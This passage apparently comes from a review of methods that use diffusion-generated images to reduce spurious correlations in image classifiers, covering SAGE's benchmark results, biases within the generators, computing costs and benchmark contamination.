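| Vanilla, last layer retrained on generated images | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Full SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Best other method | 88.7 | 78.0 | 73.5 |

The second and third rows use the same clusters and the same number of images, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of what generation contributes. Generated images beat real ones by 5.1 points on Waterbirds, 10.5 on CelebA and 5.5 on MetaShift. Adding generated images to the main training set, as full SAGE does, brought another 3.6 to 6.2 points. On CelebA, however, more than half of the total gain over the vanilla model came from balancing real images by cluster, which requires no generator. SAGE also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.5%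 to 90.1%. CHORD reached a higher worst-group accuracy of 89.06% on CelebA, but it uses the dataset's validation images, which SAGE does not.

MetaShift, with only 1,024 training images, is the most interesting of the three for anyone with little data. In this version, the training photographs show cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bicycles, while all the test photographs show animals on shelves. The training set therefore has no cats on benches or dogs on beds to use as exceptions. SAGE doesn't create these combinations either, because each token belongs to one class. Its gain on MetaShift presumably comes from a better balance among the backgrounds each class already has. The smaller test group contains 201 cats, so one photograph changes its accuracy by half a percentage point. The classifier also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, unlike those that Arora and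 Mazumder trained on small datasets. SAGE has not been compared with hybrid samples.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well the clusters matched the bias attribute. Purity, the share of images that have the most common bias attribute in their cluster, was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. A strongly biased class has high purity even without clustering. Based on the published group counts, treating each class as a single cluster would give about 86%, 58% and 63%. Clustering therefore raised purity by about 40 points on CelebA, where the bias attribute is gender, but by less than 10 points on the other two datasets.

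The amount and kind of generated data also mattered. Without last-layer retraining, adding generated images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 77.5%. Half as many images gave no improvement, and a quarter as many lowered accuracy to 65.9%. The same number of images from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning gave 70.5%. These differences are uncertain because the vanilla model's standard deviation across runs was 4.2 points. On MetaShift, retraining the last layer with only two generated images per cluster gave 62.6%, slightly worse than not retraining it.

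### Biases in the generator

A pretrained generator has learned correlations of its own. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, found that Stable Diffusion often generated water when prompted for a waterbird on land, so a method that requests this exception may get another typical image. To fix this, they fine-tune the generator separately on each combination of class and bias attribute, or on clusters within each combination, but this requires bias labels. According to Luo and colleagues, the clustered version reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA, slightly below SAGE on both.

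A generator can also strengthen a correlation. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses the term amplification bias for a shift in an attribute's proportions away from those in the training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept each trained diffusion model fixed and showed that changing only its sampling settings can alter the size and direction of this shift.

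One of these settings is the guidance scale, the factor w that Ciranni and colleagues used in Diffusing DeBias. On BFFHQ and a two-class version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds, a higher scale produced a larger share of bias-aligned images. At low scales, that share could fall below its level in the training data.

The number of steps in which the model removes noise had a similar effect. When Roos and colleagues generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on this number. Image quality soon stopped improving as the number of steps increased, but the share of men kept rising. Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some images away from the most typical result. They don't know the share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so the experiment shows that the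 settings change the bias, but it can't show whether the model amplifies it.

This matters for SAGE because Luo and colleagues did not check the background of each generated bird. They estimate that synthesis raised landbirds on water from 3.8% to 21.6% of the Waterbirds training set, and waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. These estimates assume that the generated images have the same mix of backgrounds as the clusters they are based on. If the generator produced the usual background more often than that, the true shares would be lower.

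Editing a real photograph leaves the generator less freedom, but can still fail. Twenty-two people rated BiasEdit's edits to 80 photographs of doctors and nurses, giving an average score of 4.1 out of 5 for whether the intended change was correct. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used newer tools to make images that contradict expectations, such as animals with the wrong number of legs. Its rejection rates are consistent with generators tending to produce familiar attributes, although images were also rejected for being ambiguous or of poor quality.

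Images with artefacts can still be useful. On Dogs & Cats, DiffInject sometimes gave an animal mixed black and white fur instead of fully changing its colour. Ko and colleagues kept such images in the training set to avoid selecting only the successful ones, and suggest that the mixed colours may have helped. They did not test this by removing those images.

### Cost and unfamiliar images

A pretrained generator doesn't have to be trained from scratch, but using one can still take a lot of computing time or memory. DiffuBias took about 3 hours to generate its images for BFFHQ, compared with more than 35 hours to train and run A2. BiasEdit requires up to 50 GB of graphics memory. For SAGE, fine-tuning and generating the main set of images took about 17 GPU-hours on Waterbirds and 152 on CelebA.

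*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which is not about debiasing, used a commercial editor on 5,079 images. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of them, and the whole set took almost 17 hours with two parallel workers and cost about 643 yuan. At the same rate, making BiasEdit's two copies of each of the 19,200 BFFHQ images would take about 128 hours and cost roughly 4,900 yuan.

A more serious concern is that the generators may have been pretrained on the benchmark images or similar ones. Ko and colleagues pretrained DiffInject's generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10, FFHQ and a collection of animal faces. BFFHQ is a subset of FFHQ, so its generator was trained on a wider set of faces, including the young men and old women that are rare in BFFHQ. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion was trained on many natural images like those in their main benchmarks. Such pretraining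 would also help someone classifying ordinary photographs, but it makes the results a poor guide to performance on specialised images.

The main tests of BiasEdit and SAGE leave out Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the earlier generators did badly. Luo and colleagues tested SAGE on photographs of skin lesions, in which hair and gel bubbles are misleading cues. They measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing. SAGE scored highest, at 57.8% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, but this is still not far above chance. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 55.1%.

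Another option is to train the generator on images from the same field. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), researchers created a correlation between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They trained generators on these biased data and used them to add images with the opposite correlation. When 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had the condition, the classifier's score in one experiment rose from 78.7 without synthetic images to between 80.3 and 82.2 with them. The generators helped despite the bias in their training data, but the researchers already knew that sex was the attribute to change.
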